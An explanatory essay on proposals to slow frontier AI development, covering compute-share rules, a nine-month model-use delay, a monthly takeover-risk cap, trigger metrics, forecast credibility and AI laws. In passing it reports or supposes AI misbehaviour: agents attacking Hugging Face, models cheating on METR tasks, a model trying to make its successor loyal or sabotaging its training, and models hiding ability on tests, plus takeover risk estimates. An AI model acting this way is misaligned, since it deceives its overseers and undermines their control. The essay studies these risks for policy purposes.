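In late July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI might soon improve faster than anyone could understand or control, and that competition discouraged companies and countries from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

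Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, stresses that the letter asks for preparation, not a slowdown now. Even someone who expects AGI in 2040 could have signed it. He also quotes a count, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, that put the signers at about 4% of the workforce at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But they included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

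Amodei called for an actual slowdown on 12 September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second is that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown what a badly aligned swarm might do. Amodei feared that a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He thought the risk would fall greatly if a slowdown gained "an extra year or two" and companies spent that time on alignment.

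He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers from the weak models of the time. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By the same reasoning, if AGI arrives in 2036, an extra year of research in 2035 would probably be more useful than one in 2027.

The letter doesn't describe a mechanism, and the essay leaves open when a slowdown should begin. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* tries to answer both questions. The team wrote it in under a week, shortly after the letter came out, and calls its proposals tentative.

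### Three ways to limit research

The team's first option is a temporary pause on improving the best models, including those that companies use only internally. The government could require companies to spend all their computing power on *external inference*, which means running existing models for customers. Companies could still prepare training data in advance and make existing models cheaper to run, but they couldn't train a new frontier model. The team sees this as a stopgap and would skip it if catastrophic capabilities seemed far enough away.

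The second option requires companies to devote minimum shares of their computing power to certain uses. For example, they might have to use at least 70% to serve customers and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making AI more capable. Regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capabilities research, so the proposal would also require companies to publish the code and results of all research done with the 25%. A company that used this share to improve its models would pay for all of the research and give its competitors the results.

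Publication might discourage companies from testing safety methods on their production code, for fear of leaking it. The team would therefore start with a safety share of about 5%, allow some secrets, and raise the share once the rules were working. A company could also get around the 70% share by selling computing power to an outside firm, having that firm generate training data, and buying the data back. The team would ban such purchases, along with training on customers' data, and put auditors inside the companies to check.

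Under the third option, companies could use a model to help with AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. The team would choose either this option or the minimum shares, although it might still keep the safety share.

The nine-month rule slows research more when AI is advancing faster. A nine-month-old model is nine months behind at the usual pace of progress, but almost four years behind if a takeoff would otherwise fit five years of ordinary progress into one. The public would also get new models before the developer's own researchers could use them, and the rule would delay any attempt by a model to sabotage its successor's training. But auditors would have to decide what counts as AI research, and exceptions for testing or safety work would make the rule easier to evade.

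Anthropic has adopted a much weaker version. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, and that the delay could grow. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Amodei suggests a law might require 60 to 90 days. Even 90 days is only a third of the AI Futures Project's figure. Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment.

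*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders think slowing down is too weak and have a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI.

### One per cent a month

The fourth option limits risk directly. The government would appoint several outside assessors, give them the same access as employees, and have them estimate the chance that each company's work would lead to an existential catastrophe in the coming period. If the average of the assessors' estimates for a company was above the legal maximum, that company would have to make its work safer or slow down.

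The team considers a risk cap the best option if the government implements it well. Suppose a company catches a model trying to make the next model loyal to it. Slowing down would help a little, but the company needs to withdraw the model that did this, and a risk cap rewards it for doing so. A cap also rewards companies for choosing safer designs that need ten times as much computing power, and lets them move faster when they have good evidence of safety.

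In the team's example, AI would take 1.5 years at full speed to go from the Automated Coder to outperforming top experts at virtually everything. A takeoff at full speed would carry a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and the cap would reduce this to about 40% while keeping the US ahead of China. With three frontier companies, the team says, that means a risk of roughly 1% per company per month. The figures fit if the takeoff still lasts 18 months. If r is the monthly risk from each company, then:

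1 − (1 − r)^(3 × 18) = 0.4, so r ≈ 0.9%

At full speed, the same calculation gives about 2.5% a month.

However, the purpose of pacing is to make the takeoff longer, and a monthly limit allows more total risk the longer it lasts. If the takeoff took 30 months and each company used its full 1%, the chance of a takeover would be:

1 − 0.99^(3 × 30) ≈ 60%

To keep the total at 40%, the monthly limit would have to be a little under 0.6%. So such a law would need to cap the total as well as the monthly amount.

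The team admits that a 1% risk is enormous. American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. A 1% risk spread evenly over a month is about 14,000 times that hourly rate, and the disaster would be far worse.

The assessors would also be guessing, since there has been no AI takeover to show how reliable the warning signs are. Companies would press them for low estimates, and a government could use high ones to punish a company it disliked. Fixed computing shares are cruder, but they apply equally to everyone. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz doubts that anyone can write a risk-report requirement that an unwilling company would find hard to game.

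### When to start

The whole team is confident that aggressive pacing would be good from roughly the Automated Coder onwards. When they wrote the proposal, members' median dates for that milestone ranged from 2027 to 2030. Some thought starting aggressively right away would clearly do more good than harm, while others thought it would make little difference or help slightly. They all supported moderate trials, such as requiring companies to devote 5% to 20% of their computing power to published safety research.

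One reason to start early is that a government that waits for the milestone might never start. It could change its mind, or people could argue about whether AI had reached the milestone until AI had passed more dangerous ones. Starting early also sets a precedent and gives officials practice.

The main reason to wait until coding is automated is that slowing down earlier mostly delays that milestone and adds less time to the takeoff that follows. The extra time is then poorly placed if most of the danger comes during the takeoff, when more capable AIs could also help with safety research. Computing shares are especially likely to have this problem, because a constant share adds most of its extra time at lower capability levels. The nine-month rule has more of its effect later.

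Pacing could also use up America's lead over China. AI Futures Project puts that lead at about four to eight months in raw capability. But Chinese companies learn a lot from American models and algorithms, so the team estimates they would need about a year to catch up if American progress stopped. Both figures are rough, and the success of the Chinese model Kimi K3 suggests the lead may be closer to four months than eight.

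If the estimate of a one-year lead is right, the US could slow down alone for only the first year of Amodei's "year or two". A second year would require Chinese cooperation or a longer lead. Amodei hopes to protect the lead with chip controls and measures against model theft and distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

The team replies that American companies can't yet protect their models from foreign governments. If they raced ahead, China might steal the results almost immediately. Slowing down while improving security could therefore leave the US with a larger lead when AI became most dangerous. This is plausible only if the companies improve their security during the slowdown.

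### A preference nobody can observe

The Automated Coder milestone is useful to forecasters, but regulators would find it hard to use. No company actually has to choose between laying off its software engineers and giving up AI, so officials can't observe which it would prefer. If they asked, an executive who wanted to avoid regulation would say the engineers were indispensable, and officials would have trouble proving otherwise.

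Regulators could instead measure coding uplift by taking AI away from randomly chosen teams for a few weeks and comparing how much they got done with how much other teams did. They could use Kokotajlo's figure of about 20 as the threshold. But companies would resist an experiment that slowed their best engineers, and staff who had grown used to AI might work unusually badly without it, which would exaggerate the uplift.

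Asking employees is easier but much less reliable. In informal polls in October 2026, Anthropic staff estimated that the company's latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR considered the polls very weak evidence. If the highest answer were right, Kokotajlo's uplift formula would put the Automated Coder in February 2027, about four months after the polls, instead of May 2028.

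### Three substitutes

METR's time horizons measure what AI can do without relying on anyone's opinion, but they depend on how METR scores cheating. In June 2026 its estimate for one model was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it treated the runs in which the model cheated. If a law had set the trigger at 40 hours, roughly a working week, the choice of scoring rule would have decided whether pacing began. The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. With horizons doubling every four months, that gap would shift the trigger date by more than 18 months.

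Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. This is closer to what worries people, but Anthropic chose the definition and used its own models for the ratings. The trend is also hard to extrapolate. The share would reach 50% in about six more months if it kept rising by the same number of points each month, but in about five weeks if it kept multiplying at the same rate.

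A third possibility is to start pacing when research has moved at twice its earlier speed for a sustained period. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which led to that autumn's shorter forecasts, took 11 weeks and measured the speed-up against a baseline of March 2024 to October 2025. On Anthropic's own index of benchmarks, progress was 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

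A regulator with a threshold of 2 could have defended either starting the slowdown or waiting. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate runs from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. A law that required AI to have caused the doubling would not yet have applied if METR's tentative 80% share for AI means 80% of the extra 0.9, because AI alone would then have raised the speed to only about 1.7.

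People already disagree about a trigger of this kind. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Cotra, who works at METR, thought the report showed that Anthropic had crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes him promising that Anthropic would soon publish its own analysis of where it stood against the policy.

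Outsiders can't settle the matter, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. The company said publishing it could help other developers go faster. That is a sensible reason to keep it from the public, but a regulator would need to see it.

| Trigger | Why it might go off too early | Why it might go off too late | How a company could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Cheating counts as success | The tests leave out the strongest internal models | Train models to do badly on the tests |
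| Share of research led by AI | AI leads many small tasks but few important ones | People still sign off on work they no longer understand | Redefine "leads" |
| Doubled research speed | The comparison period was unusually slow | AI makes up for a slowdown in chips, so the overall pace stays the same | Choose favourable benchmarks |

Regulators who tested only public models would get the warning late. Anthropic published a speed-up of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models.

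Auditors have some defences against gaming. They could train a copy of a model on AI research tasks to see whether it had been hiding its ability. They could also use other AIs to search the company's records for signs that it had taught the model to underperform. Both methods require access inside the company. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*, six METR researchers have had nearly the same access as Anthropic employees since mid-October. Mowshowitz thinks the access falls short of what Amodei promised, because companies want to protect their intellectual property.

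Combining measures would help a little. If three measures were each wrong 20% of the time, independently, a rule requiring two of them to agree would be wrong about 10% of the time. In practice, they would often be wrong together because they rely on the same company's data and on tests of the same models.

### Automation in 2028 or 2036

The table compares two cases, in which AI would become an Automated Coder in January 2028 or January 2036 if nobody intervened. For each case, it shows how much computing power companies would have to set aside for published safety research between January 2027 and that date. One unit is everything the companies' computers can do in a year, and for simplicity their capacity stays constant.

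| Policy from January 2027 | Automation in 2028 | Automation in 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Full safety share (25%) | 0.25 years of computing | 2.25 years |
| Trial safety share (5%) | 0.05 years | 0.45 years |
| No safety share until the trigger | None | None |

Some of the research would be useful, so this is not all waste. The larger drawback of aggressive pacing is that, with only 5% of computing power left for improving models, the public would wait longer for better AI. The milestone would also come later, which would prolong the restrictions.

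Starting the slowdown early looks even worse if automation is far off, because of the US lead over China. The team estimates that China would catch up in about a year if the US stopped in January 2027. The US would then have lost its lead just before the most dangerous period if automation were due in 2028, but eight years too soon if it were due in 2036. The US might build a new lead in the meantime, but nobody could count on that.

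Even a trial could slightly reduce the US lead if it ran for nine years. If devoting 5% of computing power to safety slowed American progress by 5% and China kept its usual pace, the US would lose up to five months of its lead by 2036. The actual loss would probably be smaller, because progress doesn't fall in proportion to computing power and Chinese companies would have less to copy. Still, the possible loss is a reason to review the trial every few years instead of assuming that small programmes can run forever.

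If the trigger went off in 2028 but automation didn't come until 2036, it would do much the same damage as starting too early. The law could limit that damage by ending aggressive pacing after six months unless new measurements confirmed that the milestone had been reached. Missing the milestone is more dangerous, because in an 18-month takeoff, a six-month delay in recognising it uses up a third of the time, and METR's study alone took 11 weeks. If automation comes in 2036, assessors would at least have had years to practise and to find out which measures had given false alarms.

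The nine-month rule depends less than the other options on getting the trigger right. If officials introduced it in 2027 and AI then improved slowly, researchers would be using tools only slightly worse than the newest ones. If coding was automated in 2028 and progress sped up sharply, the rule would become much stricter without anyone having to announce the milestone. Sceptics of a fast takeoff should also find the rule easier to accept, since they would expect it to slow research very little. It would still require auditors inside the companies from the beginning, and foreign competitors could keep using their newest models. Starting with a wait of a month or two, and lengthening it as measured research speed rises, would be less burdensome.

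## What missed forecasts do to credibility

A government will slow AI development only if it believes the people who say AI is becoming dangerous. Some of that belief was at risk in November 2025, after Kokotajlo moved his AGI forecast to around 2030.

In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of neuroscience at New York University, treated this as an admission of defeat. He had called the scenario a work of fiction when it came out. He now argued that the US had based its national policy on an idea that lacked sound analysis, and that AGI would not arrive in President Trump's second term. By Marcus's account, Sriram Krishnan, then a senior policy adviser at the White House, was furious at having bought what Marcus called "a bill of goods".

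Krishnan also suggested that Dwarkesh Patel, whose podcast had helped to publicise the scenario, invite Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander back to explain what had changed. Mowshowitz, in *AI 144 Thanks for the Models*, thought this was a good idea but rejected critics' demands for a new title or a "retraction". He argued that nobody can retract a hypothetical scenario, and that changing its dates every few months would only confuse people.

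Marcus was right that people in power had noticed *AI 2027*. Vice-president JD Vance appeared to refer to it in a May 2025 interview, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. But it is hard to find a national policy based on it. The US government started no AGI project, and it loosened chip export controls a month after the row. Marcus's claim about Trump's second term is also a forecast with a deadline, and nobody can check it until the term ends in January 2029.

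Press coverage followed in January 2026, after the team released its new forecasting model. The Washington Post's headline was "The world has a few more years", and eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) described the authors as "backpedaling". In a correction that month, AI Futures Project said it had never been confident about 2027, but conceded that it hadn't displayed its old medians very prominently. It added a paragraph about uncertainty to the scenario's foreword and changed its website to show Kokotajlo's forecast by default.

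### A year in the title

Kokotajlo chose the title *AI 2027* because he thought 2027 was the single most likely year for powerful AI to arrive. When the scenario came out, he put the chance of powerful AI by 2027 at about 40%, and the team as a whole put it at roughly 30%, according to Mowshowitz. So he and the team thought it would probably not arrive by the end of that year.

They chose the details of the story in the same way. Lifland told AXRP that the team picked whatever seemed most likely at each point, even when it was still unlikely overall. He recalled giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals that the AIs develop in the story. A plot made of many such choices is almost certain to be wrong somewhere, so a reader who treats it as a single prediction will expect far too much accuracy.

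*AI 2027* was open about this. A footnote on its front page gave longer median timelines, and Alexander's launch post for Astral Codex Ten had the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". But far more people saw the title than the footnote. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, reports that about a million people visited the site in the first few weeks and that videos based on the scenario drew millions of views. The New York Times ran Douthat (2025), *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, under the headline "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination". A host of the podcast Bankless introduced Kokotajlo by telling listeners they could guess the year he predicted from his report's name.

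So the title invited the misreading, even though the text corrected it. Some critics blame the whole format. The newsletter jasmi.news cites one who thought the scenario had created a dangerous illusion of certainty, given the errors in the model behind it. The newsletter's writer, though, liked the format and the debate it started. Mowshowitz's defence is that people ought to hear about something this important if it has a large chance of happening in 2027. That is a good reason for writing the scenario but a weaker one for putting the year in its name. The team still put a year in the title of its next scenario, *AI 2040*.

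### The crying-wolf argument

Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, fears "a boy-who-cried wolf situation when true AGI does arrive". The argument has four steps:

1. Someone publicises a vivid date for a disaster.
2. The date passes and nothing happens.
3. People take the next warning less seriously.
4. When the danger is real, they haven't protected themselves.

*AI 2027*'s audience is ample evidence for the first step. The second step hasn't quite happened, because as of early December 2026 the year 2027 hadn't begun, and the *AI 2027* team had moved its forecasts back towards it. Critics had called it a failure when the team changed its mind about a date that was still in the future.

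Anthropic's prediction will come due sooner, since the company has said it expects AI on the level of AGI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* expects this to be clearly refuted by the middle of that year, although the post predates METR's report on how fast Anthropic was progressing. The post also says it is unclear what probability Anthropic has in mind, since "we expect" suggests more than 50% but some of the company's statements are weaker. If 2027 passes without such AI, people will argue about what Anthropic meant as well as whether it was wrong.

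The third step, losing trust after a missed date, is partly just good reasoning. Suppose a listener gives equal odds to two views of AI, one held by a worried forecaster and the other by a sceptic who puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2027 at 5%. If the forecaster's figure is p and the year passes quietly, the listener's trust in the forecaster should fall from 50% to:

(1 − p) / [(1 − p) + 0.95]

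| Chance the listener thinks the forecaster gave | Trust after a quiet 2027 |
|---|---|
| 30% | 42% |
| 40% | 39% |
| 70% | 24% |
| 95% | 5% |

After a miss, a listener who knew that Kokotajlo had said 40% should trust him only a little less, while one who took the title as a near-certainty should hardly trust him at all. Most of the damage to his credibility in this example therefore comes from misreading the forecast.

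Stating the odds doesn't protect a forecaster's credibility forever, though. If someone gave a 40% chance of AGI within two years, repeated that forecast every two years, and AGI still hadn't arrived after fourteen, trust in the forecaster would rightly fall from 50% to about 4%. A forecaster who predicts later dates as evidence comes in loses much less trust, which is a reason to welcome the kind of revisions the press mocked.

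A single date is also too little evidence to judge a forecaster's ability. In 2021 Kokotajlo published his predictions for the years up to 2026, and Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026) judges them "frighteningly accurate". The headlines were about a forecast that was too early, but two of the mistakes that Alexander lists were forecasts that were too late. The US restricted chip exports to China, and AI beat people at the board game *Diplomacy*, earlier than Kokotajlo had expected. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* finds that a wider group of forecasters expected more progress in 2025 than occurred. People who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to make more aggressive forecasts, but the author doesn't think that forecasters as a whole should change their views much.

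Nobody can observe the fourth step for AGI early enough for the observation to be useful, so the best evidence comes from other hazards, especially tornadoes.

### False alarms in tornado warnings

About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms. The rate varies by area, so researchers can compare places where false alarms are common with places where they are rare.

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Simmons and Sutter compared tornado casualties from 1986 to 2004 in places with different recent false-alarm rates. They used a regression to hold other factors, such as a storm's strength, constant. Where the recent local false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher, a tornado killed between 12% and 29% more people and injured between 14% and 32% more. This is a large effect, and it is measured in deaths rather than interview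 answers. But Simmons and Sutter didn't observe anyone ignoring a warning, and places with many false alarms may differ in other ways that their regression missed.

*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) reports four surveys of 4,162 residents of the southeastern US. Neither the false-alarm rate in a resident's county nor the number of warnings predicted whether that person took protective action. Residents thought warnings were more accurate than they are, and their guesses about the false-alarm rate bore no relation to the local figures. Oddly, the people who guessed the highest rates were more likely to take shelter.

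The two results are hard to reconcile. People can't react to a statistic they don't know, so if false alarms do lead to deaths, the reason is probably something more personal, such as the memory of an hour wasted in the basement. But people may also tell a survey that they would take shelter and then not do it when the siren sounds. On this evidence, a crying-wolf effect is possible, and perhaps large, but unproven.

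A laboratory experiment suggests adding probabilities to forecasts as a remedy. *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) describes how volunteers decided night after night whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost money, but leaving the roads untreated brought a large penalty if they froze. The volunteers received advice from a computer, which gave false alarms at different rates. Very high and very low rates both led to worse decisions, while slightly lowering the rate did not significantly change how often people followed the advice. Volunteers who were also shown the probability of freezing followed the advice more often and made better decisions.

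Warnings can also come too early. Black and Ashley (2011) describe earlier work by Simmons and Sutter on lead time, the gap between a warning and the tornado. Warnings up to about 15 minutes ahead reduced casualties, and deaths fell most at 10 to 15 minutes. With longer lead times, more people died than with no warning at all. One possible reason is that people who see nothing happen decide the alarm was false and leave shelter. An AI warning issued in 2025 for a danger that arrives in 2040 has a similar problem, since people would have fifteen years to decide it was false.

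### From tornadoes to AGI

Nobody can calculate a false-alarm rate for AGI warnings as they can for tornado warnings, which recur and prove right or wrong within hours. AGI will arrive at most once, and a forecaster whose date passes without it can name a later one. A household can easily shelter from a tornado for an hour, but a legislature responding to an AGI warning has to pass laws, spend money and offend companies, and its opponents will bring up every missed date.

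A missed forecast can also weaken belief in the hazard itself. People in Oklahoma know that tornadoes are real, so after a false alarm they conclude only that this storm missed. Nobody has seen an AI take over anything like a country. When a predicted date for a takeover passes, some people will conclude that the forecaster was early, and others that the danger was imaginary. This should make false alarms more harmful for AGI than for tornadoes, while the small number of alarms should make them less harmful. We can't tell from the weather research which effect is stronger, and its percentages certainly don't carry over to AGI.

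A warning that prevents a disaster can also look like a false alarm. Before 2000, programmers spent years repairing software that stored the year as two digits. Little went wrong on 1 January, and many people now remember the episode as a panic. If a slowdown or better security prevented an AI disaster in 2028, sceptics could likewise cite the uneventful year as evidence that there had never been any danger.

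### Has trust actually fallen?

No pollster appears to have asked the same question about trust in AI warnings before and after the revisions. The closest polls measure worry about AI. In a survey Mowshowitz discussed that same November, AI mattered more to American voters than climate change and abortion but much less than health care and the cost of living. He also reports an interview with Eileen Yam, who studies public opinion at the Pew Research Center and found that Americans disliked AI more over time and expected it to make their lives worse.

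This concern was growing before the revisions, and much of it is about jobs and children, so it doesn't show whether people believe warnings about AGI. Even large changes in concern can be hard to see in polls. *AI 2027* guessed that only about 4% of Americans would name AI as the country's most important problem in Gallup's regular poll in 2027, because that number rarely moves. Climate change had recently scored 1%. A better test would be to tell half of a poll's respondents about the revised forecasts, then ask all of them how seriously they take a new warning.

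Officials' actions offer a little more evidence. In May 2026, White House adviser Krishnan was part of the team that got Google, Microsoft and xAI to agree to let the US government examine their models before release, according to ThePrint. Four months later, a Senate subcommittee invited Kokotajlo to testify. Any credibility Kokotajlo had lost hadn't stopped politicians from listening to him, or stopped Krishnan, despite his anger, from working on safeguards.

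Events probably explain this better than people's willingness to forgive missed forecasts. Claude Mythos Preview had shown by then how well AI could hack, and in July OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Capabilities had also kept rising. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the team's August forecast, put real progress at 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. If that pace held, the events the scenario places at the end of 2027 would happen between spring 2028 and spring 2029. People are unlikely to dismiss a warning as a false alarm if it is only a year or so early and incidents occur in the meantime.

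If AGI took until 2040, most voters would by then have used AI every day for years without any catastrophe, and it would look safe to them. A decade's error also matters more for some policies than for others. It hardly affects the case for protecting whistleblowers, but it can turn an immediate pause from a clearly worthwhile policy into a serious mistake. People who defend early warnings still say that a decade's error is small for something so important, and even Marcus half agrees, because he thinks that 10 or even 20 years is not a lot of time to prepare.

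Keeping quiet has costs too. Suppose a warning prevents a loss of M if the danger is real, and costs F in lost trust if it isn't. Someone who puts the chance of danger at p should speak up if:

p × M > (1 − p) × F

At 30%, the loss prevented has to be only about 2.3 times as bad as the lost trust. Weather forecasters face the same trade-off. Simmons told The Christian Science Monitor, in *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, that they had adopted "a higher threshold for warning", which gives fewer false alarms but misses more storms. He sees merit in that for tornadoes, but it would be a strange choice for a danger that might come only once and leave no chance to learn from a missed warning. The formula assumes that people act on the warning, and it leaves out other ways a warning can backfire.

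Marcus describes one of those when he argues that the forecasts did most harm when people *believed* them, because they gave AI companies free publicity and persuaded the government that it had to have the technology, by force if necessary. He suggests that this partly explains why the Pentagon was so aggressive in its 2026 dispute with Anthropic, though that link is speculation. But investors and generals heard the same forecasts as legislators, and people can use a forecast that AGI is near to argue for racing as easily as for caution.

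### How to state a forecast

The icy-road experiment supports putting the probability next to the date. The volunteers had many nights of practice, and no one gets that with AGI, so the benefit may be smaller. Still, the numbers need to be where people will see them. Kokotajlo's odds from early 2026, ranging from 27% by 2028 to a small chance of a very long wait, would fit in a single sentence that would be hard to reduce to "AGI in 2030". Words such as "likely" are a poor substitute because people read very different odds into them, as a reader pointed out in a comment on AI Futures Project's correction.

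A wide range of dates without odds is safer for the forecaster but less useful. In 2023 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton expected AI to surpass people within 5 to 20 years, so nobody can call him wrong before 2043.

Forecasters should also publish every change, with the old figures beside the new ones. Mowshowitz suggested that *AI 2027*'s website show the team's current median and most likely year, with a record of past revisions. He thought that admitting the change had been honest but perhaps politically foolish. If the press treats each honest update as a retreat, forecasters will learn to make fewer of them. A public record makes updates harder to portray as retreats, because it shows forecasts moving both earlier and later. Kokotajlo and colleagues used the subtitle "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" when their dates moved earlier again in April 2026.

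People proposing a policy do best to argue for it without relying on a predicted date for AGI. A senator who supports incident reporting because AGI is expected in 2028 may face calls for its repeal in 2029 if AGI hasn't arrived. AI agents have already attacked a real company, and that reason for incident reporting will be just as good if 2030 passes without AGI.

People who want an immediate pause can't fully separate their proposal from a forecast, because part of their case is that the danger may be close. But they can say in advance what would change their minds. Someone who wants to halt training in 2027 could state which abilities AI should have by the end of 2029 if the warning is right, and which restrictions they would agree to lift if it doesn't have them.

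## Whether AI safety laws outlast the urgency that passed them

If AGI doesn't arrive until 2040, a law passed in 2027 may have to survive long periods when nothing alarming happens. The US government's first attempt to require reporting on frontier AI lasted less than fifteen months.

### A reporting rule that never took effect

On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that required the Commerce Department to collect regular reports from developers of "dual-use foundation models". These are general-purpose AI models that could seriously threaten security, public health or the economy. The department sent companies a compulsory one-off survey in January 2024 and proposed a permanent rule that September.

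The proposal in the Federal Register (2024) would have required a company to email the department every quarter if it planned, within the next six months, to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations or acquire a computing cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second. At its theoretical top speed, a cluster of that size would take about twelve days to perform 10²⁶ operations. After receiving the email, officials would have asked about the company's training plans, its protection of model weights and the results of its safety tests, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. Officials could also have added other questions, including ones about new dangers as AI changed.

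The department estimated that at most 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that all their reporting would take 5,000 hours a year, or $1 million a year at $200 an hour. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), a business lobby, called the estimate too low and asked for yearly reports. Even at ten times the estimate, the rule would have cost companies only $150 million over fifteen years.

The companies mostly wanted the reporting rule adjusted. Bullock (2024), in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, found that no leading developer that commented opposed compulsory reporting itself. Anthropic asked to report twice a year and to have more time to answer questions. OpenAI wanted standard questions and limits on how the government used the information. CCIA (2024), a technology trade group, suggested that companies with nothing new to report should only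 have to confirm that a cluster was still running. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a libertarian group, wanted the Commerce Department to withdraw the rule.

Bullock concluded that reporting requirements were "here to stay" unless the next administration scrapped them. President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The department had cited the order as part of its authority for the rule, and it doesn't appear to have issued a final version.

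### Why it ended

The change of party explains most of this. According to Fortune (2024), Trump began promising to drop the order soon after Biden signed it. The Republican platform of July 2024 repeated the promise, saying the order "hinders AI Innovation" and imposes "Radical Leftwing ideas". Trump revoked it with dozens of other Biden measures in the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025), which opens with complaints about diversity programmes and border policy.

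Critics also attacked the rule's legal basis. The department relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president collect information from industry for national defence. Critics said Biden was using emergency powers in peacetime. Bullock thought the critics' legal case was weak, and the developers, who would probably have had to bring any lawsuit, showed little interest in suing.

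The bigger legal weakness was that Biden had acted by executive order, so Trump could undo it with a signature. Adam Thierer, a technology analyst quoted by the R Street Institute, said the White House should not have tried to make AI laws "by executive decree". If the reporting duty had been a statute, Congress would have had to vote again to repeal it. But a change of party can threaten statutes too. The political scientists Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell found that changes in the party make-up of Congress strongly affected which federal programmes created from 1971 onwards survived.

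Doubts about the risk seem to have mattered less. *White House Orders Muscular AI Policy*, a newsletter article, reports that the administration called the rules in Biden's order "onerous and unnecessary" and a threat to American leadership. The article also says the order guarded against "hypothetical, rather than actual, AI risks", but this was the newsletter's own view.

Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI before AGI forecasts began shifting to later dates in 2025, so a missed forecast was not the reason for its repeal. The order's threshold of 10²⁶ training operations survived because California and New York copied it into their own laws.

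### Federal attempts to override the states

After states began to regulate AI, opponents turned to *pre-emption*, in which federal law overrides state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* and *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (both 2026) describe most of the attempts.

| Date | Attempt | Outcome by early December 2026 |
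|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | A ten-year ban on state AI laws, in a budget bill | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
| December 2025 | An executive order that set up a task force to sue states and withheld some broadband money from them | No court ruling yet |
| March 2026 | A White House outline for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | Congress had not enacted it |
| June 2026 | A three-year freeze on state laws, in a bipartisan House draft | 203 state lawmakers opposed a freeze, and a narrower bill followed |
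| July 2026 | A Federal Trade Commission statement that federal rules override conflicting state laws | Still a proposal |
| July 2026 | The FRONTIER Act, which would stop states adding duties on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | A sponsor was rewriting it to spare stronger state laws |

Federal officials had more success with pressure than with legislation. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the leader of Utah's senate that a transparency bill there was "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had cleared a state House committee without dissent, but it died in the senate. In May, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one while lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI were still pending. The lawsuits may not have caused the change, but Colorado's decision shows that a state can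 give up part of a law before any court or Congress overrides it.

Other politicians resisted. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law even though CCIA had asked him to veto it. Doug Fiefia, who wrote the Utah bill, later beat a sitting state senator in a Republican primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, though voters may have had other reasons for choosing him.

The November 2026 midterm elections gave Democrats majorities in both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Lori Trahan, the Democratic sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, might advance her new version of the bill without Jay Obernolte, her Republican co-author. That version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one.

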